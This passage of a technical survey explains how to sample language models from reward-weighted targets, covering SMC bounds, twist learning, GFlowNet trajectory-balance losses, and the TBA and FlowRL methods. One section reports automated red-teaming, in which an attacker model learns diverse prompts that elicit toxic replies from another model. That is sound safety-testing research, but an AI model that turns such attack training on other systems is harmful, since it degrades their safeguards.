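average of log Ẑ over seeded runs = log Z + KL(seeded runs, ordinary runs)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the ordinary average is a lower bound on log Z and the seeded average is an upper bound.

Seeding with an exact sample reveals the missing mode in the earlier example. The exact sample starts with x 44% of the time, and when it does, its weight is 800, while the other drafts have weights of about 1. The upper bound is 1.98, far above the lower bound of 0.04.

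With resampling, the exact text must be kept through every round, so Zhao and colleagues reserve a randomly chosen place for it in each one. The other N − 1 places are resampled as usual from all the weights, so they may hold extra copies of the exact text. At the next step, the reserved particle takes its next token from the exact text, and the others draw theirs from the proposal. Zhao and colleagues show that the ratio between the two procedures is still Ẑ/Z, so both bounds hold for SMC.

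### What the gap certifies

The gap between the bounds is the sum of the two KL divergences between ordinary and seeded runs. A user keeps only one text from a run, and discarding the rest can't increase a KL divergence, so the gap is at least the sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences between the returned text's distribution and the target. A small gap therefore means the sampler is close to the target in both directions.

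These are the values for importance sampling from the base model in the toy case, where log Z is 0.588:

| Drafts per run | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | True sum of both KLs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.312 | 0.924 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| 4 | 0.479 | 0.699 | 0.220 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.583 | 0.593 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

The gap overstates the distance between the returned text and the target, by a factor of about two with four drafts and by much more with 100. A wide gap can therefore mean either poor samples or a loose bound.

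The bounds hold only on average over many runs. With four drafts, 28% of ordinary runs give an estimate above Z, and 53% of seeded runs give one below it. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that generate text by diffusion, gives the same warning about a similar two-sided bound on the probability of a text.

### Getting exact samples

Rejection sampling works when the potential is a classifier's probability, because that can't exceed 1, but the method can be slow. Zhao and colleagues needed several hours to collect 2,000 exact samples for one story task and less than an hour for their review task.

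The alternative is to simulate the condition together with the text, as in the infilling training described earlier, where the base model also writes the ending. The evaluator doesn't choose the ending, so this measures average performance over the endings the model tends to write. It also gives only one exact sample per ending. *Open CDLM* notes that the simulation must sample from the model's probabilities, because if it always took the most likely token, the samples would no longer be guaranteed to be exact.

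For a fixed condition such as one star, simulating reviews and keeping only the matches is just rejection sampling.

### Finding rare toxic stories

The earlier comparison of proposals on children's stories above the 99% toxicity threshold relies on these bounds. The base model in that experiment has 33 million parameters and adds ten tokens to the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a".

Zhao and colleagues plotted both bounds against the number of particles, averaging 20 runs per point. For importance sampling from the base model, the lower bound stayed near −36, roughly the logarithm of the 10^−16 that they add to the potential to avoid taking the logarithm of zero when no draft is toxic. With learned twists, the two bounds converged for both proposals, but the base-model proposal needed orders of magnitude more particles.

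### Comparing six ways to train a sampler

The main comparison measures a single draft from each of six trained samplers. Four are twist-induced proposals, one for each learning rule in the previous section. The other two are trained directly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, minimizes the reverse KL. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimizes the forward KL by raising the probability of each draft in proportion to its importance weight. To keep the comparison fair, PPO and DPG, like the twist-induced proposals, learn an adjustment to the base model's next-token probabilities instead of changing its weights.

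There were three tasks:

- **Toxic stories.** The story model writes 20 tokens, and the potential is the classifier's probability of toxicity, with no threshold.
- **One-star reviews.** GPT-2 Medium writes ten tokens, with the one-star target from the first section.
- **Infilling.** The story model writes 15 tokens that lead into a given ten-token ending.

For the toxic stories and the reviews, Zhao and colleagues estimated log Z as the midpoint of the bounds computed with 500 drafts and used the same value for all methods. They averaged over 2,000 drafts from each sampler and 2,000 exact samples. For infilling, they used one draft and one exact sample for each of 2,000 endings. The table gives averages over five training runs, and lower is better.

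| Method | Stories, reverse KL | Stories, forward KL | Reviews, reverse KL | Reviews, forward KL | Infilling, reverse KL | Infilling, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
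| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

On the stories, PPO has the lowest reverse KL but a higher forward KL than contrastive twists or DPG, as expected of a method that neglects part of the target. The effect is mild. PPO gives a typical story from the target about 27% of the probability that the target gives it, compared with 34% for contrastive twists. PPO's forward KL is only a third higher than its reverse KL, whereas the forward KL of the toy sampler that had almost dropped x was four times its reverse KL. Contrastive twists and DPG are nearly tied in both directions.

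On the reviews, contrastive twists have the lowest KL divergence in both directions. PPO has the highest forward KL, and its reverse KL, which it is trained to minimize, is close to FUDGE's and higher than the other methods'. PPO's problem here is therefore a poor fit overall rather than mode dropping in particular. Its results also varied a lot between training runs, with a 95% interval of ±0.31 on the reverse KL.

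On infilling, DPG has clearly the lowest KL divergence in both directions, at 13.27 for reverse KL and 4.90 for forward KL. PPO is second on reverse KL but fourth on forward KL, at nearly three times DPG's value. PPO trains only on its own drafts, while DPG could use the exact target samples that come from simulating the ending. None of the methods is close to the target on this task. A typical draft from DPG is more than half a million times more likely under DPG than under the target, probably because many drafts don't fit the ending. In one example, the ending began "others and make them feel safe". DPG's text led into it with "Mia loved to help", while SIXO's read "always helped her".

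A much easier version of the task, with two generated tokens and a one-token ending, gives the clearest sign of mode dropping. PPO's reverse KL was 0.52, similar to the 0.47 for contrastive twists, but its forward KL was 1.09, against 0.25 for the twists. DPG's two KLs were 0.16 and 0.14.

Exact samples also help in training. On the story task, training DPG on the same number of exact samples lowered its KLs from 2.35 and 2.48 to 1.51 and 1.50. These KLs are higher than those in the table because training used fewer samples. Contrastive twists improved less on the stories and not at all on the reviews. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available and contrastive twists when they aren't. They don't recommend training on exact samples in practice, because collecting them by rejection is too slow.

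The bounds can also reveal a faulty sampler. Zhao and colleagues found that using DPG's learned adjustments as twists could give worse bounds than importance sampling with the same proposal. This happens because the adjustments affect the proposal only through their ratios across possible next tokens. Doubling the adjustments for every token after one particular opening leaves the proposal unchanged but doubles the weight of particles with that opening.

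### Longer texts, larger models and stronger rewards

The measured texts are at most 20 tokens long, and the models are tiny by current standards. The gap is likely to grow with length. With one draft per run, it is 0.61 for the toy problem and 6.1 for ten independent copies of it together. More particles or a better proposal can close the gap, but these experiments don't show how many particles a reply of several hundred tokens would need.

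The upper bound requires exact samples from the target, so the two-sided check is unavailable for strong rewards, which change the base model's distribution most. Zhao and colleagues raised the toxicity probability to the tenth power for stories of up to 200 tokens, and the one-star to five-star probabilities to the hundredth power for 20-token reviews. They had no exact samples for these targets, so they could show only example outputs, such as a coherent story that the classifier rated about 88% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling would be exact in principle, but with the tenth power it would accept a story rated 50% toxic with a probability of only about 1 in 1,000. Rejection sampling can't be used at all with a reward model that has no known maximum.

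No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied both bounds to a larger language model with a reward-weighted target. Loula and colleagues come closest, using the lower bound on code, SQL, planning and molecule tasks. They estimate log Z minus the reverse KL for each method, which is enough to rank methods on the same problem, and the most accurate methods were also closer to the target. But reverse KL barely penalizes a missing mode, so a method could rank well while dropping modes.

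Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, decided against the bounds because they are guaranteed to be tight only when SMC is already accurate. They instead used a task with a known target. The base distribution is a model's output under one prompt and the target is the same model's output under another, so ordinary generation gives exact samples. They ran this with Qwen3-0.6B on texts of 32 to 64 tokens and measured error by comparing average token log-probabilities under the two prompts. SMC had a lower error than importance sampling or picking the best of N drafts, and its error fell as the number of particles rose. However, this metric compares averages, so it can miss differences between distributions, as average reward can. The result also covers only targets that another prompt can produce.

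Golowich and colleagues also found that samples closer to the target aren't always more likely to be correct. On ten math problems, they varied how sharply a model that scores partial solutions separated good ones from bad ones. Settings whose intermediate distributions were further from the target often produced more correct answers. The researchers suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong partial solutions but also remove some correct ones.

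## GFlowNet fine-tuning: training a model to sample the target

Particle methods repeat their search for every request. Hu and colleagues instead fine-tune the base model so that ordinary left-to-right generation samples from the target. Their training losses come from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which they describe as diversity-seeking. The target is the optimum of these losses, but also of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With both methods, whether the model learns all of the target depends on which texts it trains on.

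### One path per text

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced GFlowNets in 2021 to generate molecules one fragment at a time. The name comes from an analogy with water flowing through pipes. Each partial object is a junction, each way of extending it is a pipe, and every finished object should receive an amount of water equal to its reward. A policy that picks each extension in proportion to the flow through its pipe then produces finished objects in proportion to their rewards.

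The flow at a partial text is the total unnormalized target probability of all complete texts that start with it. In the two-token example, the flow is 1.8 at the empty text, 0.8 at x and 1.0 at y, so the policy picks y with probability 1.0 / 1.8 = 55.6%. The flow also equals the partial text's base probability multiplied by its optimal twist, giving 0.8 × 1 for x and 0.2 × 5 for y.

Molecules are harder to sample because adding the same fragments in different orders can give the same molecule. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) show in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* that a sampler weighting each construction path by the reward of its result makes a molecule with two paths twice as often as a molecule with one path and the same reward. GFlowNets prevent this with a backward policy, which divides each molecule's reward among its paths.

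Strings can have the same problem. If a program can add characters at either end, a string of k characters has 2^(k−1) paths, as Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*. But a language model only adds tokens at the end, so each text has one path. The backward policy is then always 1 and drops out of the formulas.

### Trajectory balance

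Early GFlowNet losses compared the flow before and after a single step. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, found that these losses pass information about the reward back through long sequences too slowly, so they compared the two ends of a whole path instead. With one path per text, their loss is

loss(s) = (log Ẑ + log q(s) − log(p0(s) × φ(s)))²

Here q is the model being trained and Ẑ is a trainable number that estimates Z. The ratio p0(s) × φ(s) / q(s) is the importance weight of s, so the loss is the squared difference between log Ẑ and the log weight.

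If the loss is zero for every text s, then Ẑ × q(s) = p0(s) × φ(s) for all of them. Summing over all texts gives Ẑ = Z, because the probabilities q(s) sum to 1. Therefore q(s) = p0(s) × φ(s) / Z, which is the target. A wrong Ẑ can't give zero loss for every text. In the toy case, Ẑ = 3.6 would require the probabilities q(s) to sum to 0.5 instead of 1.

The table uses Ẑ = 1.8 and compares a model that starts as a copy of the base model with one that has reached the optimum. The log ratio is log(p0(s) × φ(s) / q(s)).

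| Text | Unnormalized target | q at the start | Log ratio at the start | Loss at the start | q at the optimum | Log ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.278 | 0.588 |
| x2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.167 | 0.588 |
| y1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.333 | 0.588 |
| y2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 | 2.23 | 0.222 | 0.588 |

Training lowers the probabilities of the x texts, whose log ratios start below log 1.8 = 0.588, and raises those of the y texts, whose log ratios start above it. At the optimum, every text has a log ratio of log 1.8.

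Like soft Q-learning, this loss requires a positive potential. For a yes/no constraint, the trainer has to give failing texts a small positive potential, so the target still includes a few of them.

### The batch-variance form

Every prompt has its own Z, so a model trained on many prompts needs many estimates. The trainer can avoid learning them by drawing N texts for the same prompt and calling their log ratios ℓ1, …, ℓN. For a fixed batch, the value of log Ẑ that minimizes the average loss is the mean of the log ratios. Substituting it gives

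batch loss = (1/N) × sum over i of (ℓi − mean of ℓ)²

This is the variance of the log importance weights. It is zero when all the weights in the batch are equal.

Suppose the batch is again x1, x1, x2 and y1, drawn from the base model. The log ratios are 0, 0, 0 and 1.39, with mean 0.35 and variance 0.36. At the optimum, all four log ratios are 0.588, so the variance is zero and the mean is log Z, although training never estimated Z.

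The disadvantage of the batch form is that it uses only the current batch. If all four drafts start with x, which happens 41% of the time at first, their log ratios are all 0 and the model learns nothing. With a learned Ẑ already close to 1.8, the same batch has a loss of 0.35 per text, and training lowers the probability of x. The learned Ẑ reflects earlier batches that included y.

### Balancing every part of a text

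Trajectory balance gives one error for the whole text, without indicating which tokens caused it. Sub-trajectory balance, from a 2023 paper by Madan and colleagues, applies the same test between any two points in a text:

loss = (log(flow at the shorter text × q(tokens in between) / flow at the longer text))²

In the toy case, the flow at y is 1.0 and the optimal q picks 2 with probability 0.4. Their product equals the flow at y2, which is 0.4, so the ratio for the step from y to y2 is 1 and the loss is zero.

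This normally requires a second network to estimate the flows. Hu and colleagues avoid it by using the fact that a language model can stop after any token. At the optimum, the flow into a partial text multiplied by the probability of stopping there must equal the reward R of the text that results. The flow is therefore R(text) / q(stop | text), and substituting this leaves only q to train. For a text of n tokens, the loss for positions i < j is

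(log [R(first i tokens) × q(tokens i+1 to j) × q(stop after j)] / [R(first j tokens) × q(stop after i)])²

and the total loss is the sum over all pairs, n(n+1)/2 of them.

For example, suppose the only possible texts are the empty text, "a" and "aa", with rewards 1, 2 and 1. The optimal policy stops immediately with probability 1/4 and stops after "a" with probability 2/3. For i = 0 and j = 1, the numerator is 1 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5 and the denominator is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, so the loss is zero.

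The loss needs a reward for every prefix of the text, including the empty one, scored as if it were the finished text. A text of n tokens therefore requires n + 1 rewards. These are easy to compute when the reward is the base model's probability of the text, but they would take much more compute with a large separate reward model that scores one text at a time.

### Training on texts from any source

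Like soft Q-learning, balance losses can train a model off-policy, using texts from any source that gives every text a nonzero probability.

Hu and colleagues build each batch from the current model, the same model at a different sampling temperature, and a replay buffer of earlier texts. The temperature is between 0.5 and 2 in their settings, so some drafts are more varied than usual and others less. The buffer holds 25 to 50 texts and favors those with high rewards. The researchers also add useful texts to it before training starts.

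Mixing sources matters most when the model has nearly stopped producing part of the target. The earlier sampler that starts with x only once in 1,000 drafts almost never has an x text in a batch of its own drafts. If the replay buffer contains x1, that text's log ratio is log 800 = 6.68, and with Ẑ = 1.8 its loss is about 37, so this one stored text strongly pushes the model to produce x more often.

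### Random numbers, sentences and stories

The experiments date from 2023 and use models with at most 6 billion parameters. To save memory, Hu and colleagues train a small set of added weights and leave the rest of each model unchanged.

In the simplest test, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had to generate a random integer between 0 and 100. Its answers were very uneven, with a KL divergence from the uniform distribution of 3.37, about as concentrated as a random choice among three or four numbers. GFlowNet training lowered the KL to 0.0000975. PPO learned to produce valid integers, but the distribution stayed skewed because the reward was the same for every valid integer and so didn't favor any of them.

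The KL of 0.0000975 is probably about as low as this test could measure. The paper plots 512,000 integers from each model, and with that many draws even a perfect uniform sampler would have an average KL of about 0.0000977 by chance. The target is also unusually easy, with only 101 valid outputs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary supervised training would work here too, since anyone can generate uniform integers.

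In the second test, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) writes the next sentence after a prompt from a web page. The reward is the probability the base model gives the sentence, raised to the power 1/T with T below 1, so likely sentences become even more likely. Lowering the sampling temperature for each token doesn't produce this power distribution, because the model can then pick a likely first word that leads only to unlikely sentences.

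The researchers drew eight sentences per prompt and measured the highest probability among them and the average distance between their embeddings. At low T, the GFlowNet found more probable sentences than diverse beam search, the strongest of the standard decoding methods on this measure. With five times as much computation, beam search about matched the GFlowNet on probability, but the GFlowNet's sentences were still much more varied. After a sentence about hockey in Houston, two outputs from diverse beam search were "That's why I'm here." and "That's why I'm doing this.", while one of the GFlowNet's was about a childhood visit to an ice rink. These measurements don't show whether the sentences occur in the proportions that the target specifies.

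In the third test, the model sees the first three sentences and the last sentence of a five-sentence story and has to write the fourth. The researchers first trained GPT-2 Large on a whole set of stories as the base model, then trained the sampler on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the completed stories at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for supervised training on the same 900 stories and 2.4 for prompting. The original human-written sentences scored 4.3. The GFlowNet's sentences were also closer to the originals on all three text-similarity measures, though similarity to one original sentence doesn't show whether the model can produce other good sentences.

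### Short rationales from a few labels

The fourth test uses GPT-J to classify sentences about movies as objective or subjective. The model writes a rationale of at most five tokens, then a label. In training, a rationale's reward is the base model's probability of that rationale followed by the correct label. At test time, the trained model is given only the sentence and writes ten rationales, each followed by a label. The final answer is a majority vote over the ten labels.

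| Method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 61.3% | 61.8% | 65.8% |
| Supervised training | 64.3% | 69.1% | 89.7% |
| GFlowNet | 71.4% | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| GFlowNet, then supervised training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 89.9% |
| GFlowNet without starting texts in the buffer | 64.7% | 68.7% | 77.0% |

The GFlowNet did better than supervised training with 10 and 20 labels and slightly worse with 50. The fourth row adds a stage that trains the base model to give the correct label after the GFlowNet's rationales. With 50 labels, this only matched supervised training.

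Much of the advantage came from rationales added to the replay buffer before training, as the last row shows. To produce them, the researchers showed the base model the correct label and asked it for a possible rationale. Without these rationales, the GFlowNet was about as accurate as supervised training when both had 10 or 20 labels, and 13 points worse when both had 50. Filling the buffer required no extra human labels, but it gave the GFlowNet a way to find good rationales that supervised training on labels alone lacks.

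### Arithmetic with a calculator

In the final test, GPT-J adds and subtracts small integers. Whenever the model writes an equals sign, a calculator fills in the result of the last two-term expression, so the model has to break longer sums into steps. It trains on 1,000 problems with three or four numbers. Problems with five numbers test whether the method extends to longer sums. The replay buffer starts with 50 worked solutions.

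| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised training | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet, 50 worked solutions | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| GFlowNet, 25 worked solutions | 48.8% | 56.8% | 24.6% |
| GFlowNet, 10 worked solutions | 58.6% | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| GFlowNet, none | 22.6% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

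With all 50 worked solutions, the GFlowNet was far ahead of every other method. Without them, it did worse than PPO at every length. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model then rarely finds a valid solution to learn from. PPO trains on its own drafts and has no replay buffer to hold the worked solutions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

Hu and colleagues attribute PPO's poor result partly to the reward, since the base model often gives higher probability to nonsense than to valid working. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, PPO's output repeated the expression without using the calculator and had a log reward of −2.39, compared with −11.72 for the correct working. They argue that the GFlowNet is robust to this problem because it matches the whole distribution instead of collapsing to one mode.

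The paper's numbers make this explanation hard to accept. If these log rewards define the target, an exact sampler would produce the repetition about 11,000 times as often as the correct working, since e^9.33 ≈ 11,000. The GFlowNet gets most of the three-number problems right, so it probably hasn't matched the target. More likely, the worked solutions kept its outputs close to valid working. The accuracy tests also used a sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes the model choose its most likely token almost every time, and combined ten answers per question. High accuracy under these conditions is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model samples the target accurately.

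### Equivalence with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy RL maximizes the average reward plus a constant α times the entropy of the policy, which rewards random choices. Its optimal policy produces each sequence of actions with probability proportional to exp(reward / α). For text, take α = 1 and use log(p0(s) × φ(s)) as the reward. The objective becomes

average of log φ(s) + average of log p0(s) + entropy of q = average of log φ(s) − KL(q, p0)

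With φ = exp(β × r), this is β times the objective J from the first section. So KL-penalized RL on a language model is maximum-entropy RL with a particular reward, and the same target distribution minimizes the GFlowNet losses.

According to *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023), the original 2021 GFlowNet paper identified this equivalence for text and other objects with a single construction path. The 2023 paper extended it to objects with several paths by adding the logarithm of the backward policy to the reward. This correction is always zero for language models.

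Some GFlowNet training losses are also equivalent to RL losses. Path consistency learning, a 2017 RL algorithm, trains a policy and a soft value function to be consistent with each other along any stretch of a sequence. Deleu and colleagues prove that its loss is α² times the sub-trajectory balance loss, with the soft value equal to α times the log of the flow. The one-token version corresponds to soft Q-learning, one of the four rules for learning twists described earlier.

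Deleu and colleagues tested both kinds of method on tasks where several paths can lead to the same object, and corrected the reward for this. One task was to generate evolutionary trees with probability proportional to exp(−number of mutations). They measured the correlation between each tree's log probability under the trained sampler and its reward, which would be 1 if the sampler matched the target exactly. Across six datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.97 for trajectory balance and from 0.61 to 0.97 for path consistency learning. The two methods had similar correlations on each dataset, and both were far from matching the target on the hardest one.

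### What training on the model's own drafts minimizes

If all the training texts come from the current model, trajectory balance changes q in the same direction, on average, as the reverse KL. The loss's gradient for a text s is

2 × (log Ẑ + log q(s) − log(p0(s) × φ(s))) × ∇ log q(s)

Averaged over drafts from q, the term with log Ẑ disappears, because the average of ∇ log q(s) is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. This leaves

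2 × average over q of (log q(s) − log(p0(s) × φ(s))) × ∇ log q(s)

The gradient of KL(q, target) is the same expression without the factor of 2. Whitammer and colleagues proved an equivalence with a KL divergence in the 2022 paper, and later work on GFlowNets and variational inference extended the result.

When a GFlowNet trains on its own drafts, it optimizes the same quantity as RL with a KL penalty and is just as prone to missing modes. Ẑ can still reduce the noise in the updates, like a baseline in RL, but it doesn't change their average direction. The difference in coverage has to come from training on other texts, such as those from a replay buffer.

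The choice of texts also matters when the network can't represent the target exactly. No setting of the weights then gives zero loss on every text, so the trained model tends to be more accurate on the texts that appear most often in training. Two GFlowNets trained with the same loss function on different texts can end up with different distributions.

### How much a small loss guarantees

Zero loss on every text guarantees an exact sampler, but training always stops with some loss remaining. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound for this case. For trajectory balance, it is

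KL(q, target) + KL(target, q) ≤ c × √(coverage × average loss)

Here c is the sum over all texts of |q(s) − target(s)|, which is at most 2. The coverage factor is the largest value of |q(s) − target(s)| / (c × μ(s)), where μ(s) is the probability that text s appears in training. It is large if training rarely includes the texts on which the model is most wrong, and infinite if training never includes them.

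The toy case shows how misleading the loss can be. The table gives the average loss for two samplers when the training texts are drawn from the sampler itself and when they are drawn uniformly from the four texts. In each case, Ẑ is set to minimize the loss.

| Sampler | Average loss on its own drafts | Average loss on all four texts equally | Sum of both KLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
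| Starts with x once in 1,000 | 0.045 | 11.2 | 2.96 |

The sampler that has almost dropped x is much further from the target than the base model, yet its loss on its own drafts is nine times lower than the base model's. Its coverage factor is 500, so the bound is 0.887 × √(500 × 0.045) ≈ 4.2, which is consistent with the true value of 2.96 but not very informative. When the four texts are equally likely, the coverage factor falls to 1.25 and the loss correctly shows that the sampler is much worse than the base model.

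A developer can't train equally on every possible 100-token text. The coverage factor also depends on the target's exact probabilities, so a developer can't compute it for a real model. A falling training loss therefore doesn't show how much of the target the model covers.

Hu, Chen and colleagues also bound how quickly the error shrinks. If training covers the texts well and several smoothness conditions hold, the average loss falls in proportion to 1/T after T steps, and the sum of both KLs falls at least as fast as 1/√T. Some error remains if the network can't represent the necessary changes. When the training texts come from a changing model, the theorem also needs the data to change slowly enough, which replay buffers can help with. They note that these conditions still need checking for neural networks in practice.

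Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, derives a similar dependence on coverage. The number of training samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the largest ratio of a text's target probability to its probability of appearing in training. For the sampler that starts with x once in 1,000 drafts, this ratio is 444 when it trains on its own drafts, compared with 1.33 when all four texts are equally likely to appear in training. Yu also proves an upper bound on the error that grows exponentially with sequence length, but actual errors may grow more slowly.

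Yu's version of trajectory balance squares the error in the ratio, Ẑ × q(s) / (p0(s) × φ(s)) − 1, while the standard version squares the ratio's logarithm. For x1 in the toy case, reducing how often the sampler starts with x from once in 1,000 drafts to once in a million raises Yu's loss only from 0.996 to 1.000, but raises the squared logarithm from 37 to 169. Yu's results therefore don't carry over directly to the standard loss.

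### Evidence from trained GFlowNets

Shen and colleagues tested how closely trained GFlowNets match their targets on biochemical design tasks small enough to list every possible object. They compared the average reward of the samples with the average an exact sampler would get. The GFlowNets started well below this level and approached it very slowly, and some had not reached it after tens of thousands of training rounds. They kept producing too many low-reward objects.

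The networks started with random weights and nearly random choices, and training didn't concentrate those choices enough, which is a different failure from mode collapse. A language model starts as a copy of the base model, so the corresponding failure would be staying too close to it. Raising the reward to a high power, which is common in this field, made the problem harder because it moved the target further from the starting point.

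Shen and colleagues recommend filling a fixed share of each training batch with the highest-reward objects found so far. Together with two changes to the network and the loss, this improved sample efficiency up to tenfold. Shen and colleagues also note that users normally don't know the target's average reward, so they can't easily tell when a GFlowNet has failed to reach it.

Hu and colleagues directly compare the model's distribution with its target only in the random-integer experiment. For the language tasks, they measure accuracy, similarity, probability and variety but do not estimate the forward KL, although the simulated endings described earlier would make this feasible for infilling at small scale.

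## Trajectory-balance training for reasoning and large models

In most of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the reward came from the base model's own probabilities. Post-training for chat and reasoning usually takes its reward from a separate reward model or from a verifier, a program that checks whether the final answer is correct. Trajectory balance needs little change for this. With φ = exp(β × r), the loss for one text is

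loss(s) = (log Ẑ + log q(s) − log p0(s) − β × r(s))²

If the verifier scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, the target makes each correct answer e^β times more likely, relative to the wrong ones, than it is under the base model. As with a yes/no constraint, the relative probabilities of the correct answers don't change. If 90% of the base model's correct solutions to a problem use algebra and 10% use geometry, a perfect sampler keeps that split. A trained model with a more even mix would get a higher diversity score but would be further from the target.

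### Generating and learning in separate processes

Ordinary RL alternates between generating a batch with the current model and updating the model on it. Because generation is much slower than learning, the hardware for learning often sits idle. Bartoldson and colleagues' Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (TBA) does both at the same time. One GPU trains the model while the others, called searchers, generate and score answers with a slightly outdated copy of it. Every k training steps, the searchers add their answers to a shared replay buffer and receive the latest weights.

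For each prompt, the trainer draws a group of answers from the buffer, typically about 20, and applies the batch-variance form of the loss. For some prompts it uses only the newest answers. For the rest it draws from the whole buffer. Sometimes it favors high-reward answers, and sometimes it samples evenly across high and low rewards, because training only on high-reward answers could reduce diversity.

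Standard policy-gradient methods estimate an average over texts from the current model, so texts from an older copy of the model bias the estimate. Trajectory balance imposes a condition on each text separately, and that condition is the same whichever model wrote the text. To train on an older text, the trainer recomputes q(s) with the current weights.

In the toy example, suppose a searcher stored y2 early in training. If the current model gives y2 a probability of 5%, its log ratio is 2.08, above log Z = 0.588, and the update makes y2 more likely. If the model already gives it 22.2%, the log ratio equals log Z and nothing changes. If training has overshot to 40%, the log ratio is 0, and an update on the same stored text makes y2 less likely. An update based on the reward alone would raise the probability of y2 in all three cases, because y2 has the highest reward.

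Stale texts leave the optimum unchanged, but they can slow or harm training. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the share of prompts that use only the newest answers in a summarization task. A larger reward model preferred 67% of the summaries when that share was 0.4, 82% when it was 0.5 and 80% when it was 0.6. They conclude that off-policy training works well as long as the mix includes recent samples.

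### Speed, reward and diversity in TBA

TBA's clearest gain was speed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Bartoldson and colleagues started from a 1-billion-parameter model with 40.3% accuracy and gave every method four GPUs. TBA trained nearly 50 times faster than VinePPO, a PPO variant and the only baseline with similar accuracy. It was also 1.5 times faster and 1.8% more accurate than an asynchronous version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

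On summarization, TBA was about five times faster than asynchronous DPO, but the quality gains were small. With a 410-million-parameter model, TBA and PPO both had a win rate of 86%, compared with 85% for ordinary online DPO and 82% for REINFORCE leave-one-out, a simpler policy-gradient method. The baseline results on both tasks came from earlier papers.

The third task was red-teaming, in which one model learns to write varied prompts that make another model produce toxic replies. The baseline was an earlier GFlowNet method that alternates between generation and training on one GPU. Diversity is the average cosine distance between the prompts' embeddings. The GPU-hours column gives the reported hours multiplied by the number of GPUs.

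| Attacker model | Method | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Diversity | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Synchronous GFlowNet | 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 0.65 | 96.6% |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 4 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 0.42 | 94.5% |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 16 | 2.5 | 40 | 0.45 | 96.0% |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 64 | 2.9 | 186 | 0.49 | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Synchronous GFlowNet | 1 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 0.32 | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TBA | 8 | 5.7 | 45.6 | 0.35 | 98.1% |
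| Llama 3.2 1B | TBA, larger buffer | 8 | 5.7 | 45.6 | 0.37 | 94.8% |

TBA finished sooner than the baseline in every comparison, but only its four-GPU run used less total compute. Bartoldson and colleagues list improved diversity among TBA's advantages. Adding searchers made the GPT-2 attacker's prompts more diverse, but even with 64 GPUs they were much less diverse than the synchronous GFlowNet's. With Llama, TBA's prompts were slightly more diverse and slightly less often toxic.

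Embedding distance is only a proxy for coverage. Bartoldson and colleagues also report an approximate KL divergence for their summarization experiments, but it measures distance from the starting model. None of these results shows how far the trained models are from the target distribution.

### FlowRL: trajectory balance for long reasoning

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied the loss to chains of reasoning of up to about 8,000 tokens, where log q(s) is a sum of thousands of terms and its gradient can become unmanageably large. For a text of n tokens, their loss is

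loss(s) = w × (log Ẑ + (1/n) × log q(s) − β × r̂(s) − (1/n) × log p0(s))²

A small network predicts log Ẑ from the prompt. The loss differs from ordinary trajectory balance in three places.

The factor 1/n turns each total log probability into an average per token, which keeps the gradients of long answers under control.

The weight w is the current model's probability of the answer divided by the probability under the model that generated it, clipped to a narrow range around 1. It corrects for reusing answers from a slightly older model.

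The normalized reward r̂ is the verifier's reward minus the average reward of the eight answers sampled for the same prompt, all divided by the standard deviation of those eight rewards. If four of the eight answers are correct, the correct ones get 1 and the wrong ones get −1.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on math, and a 7-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model on code. The math columns below give the average accuracy on six benchmarks. LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+ are programming benchmarks. All scores are percentages.

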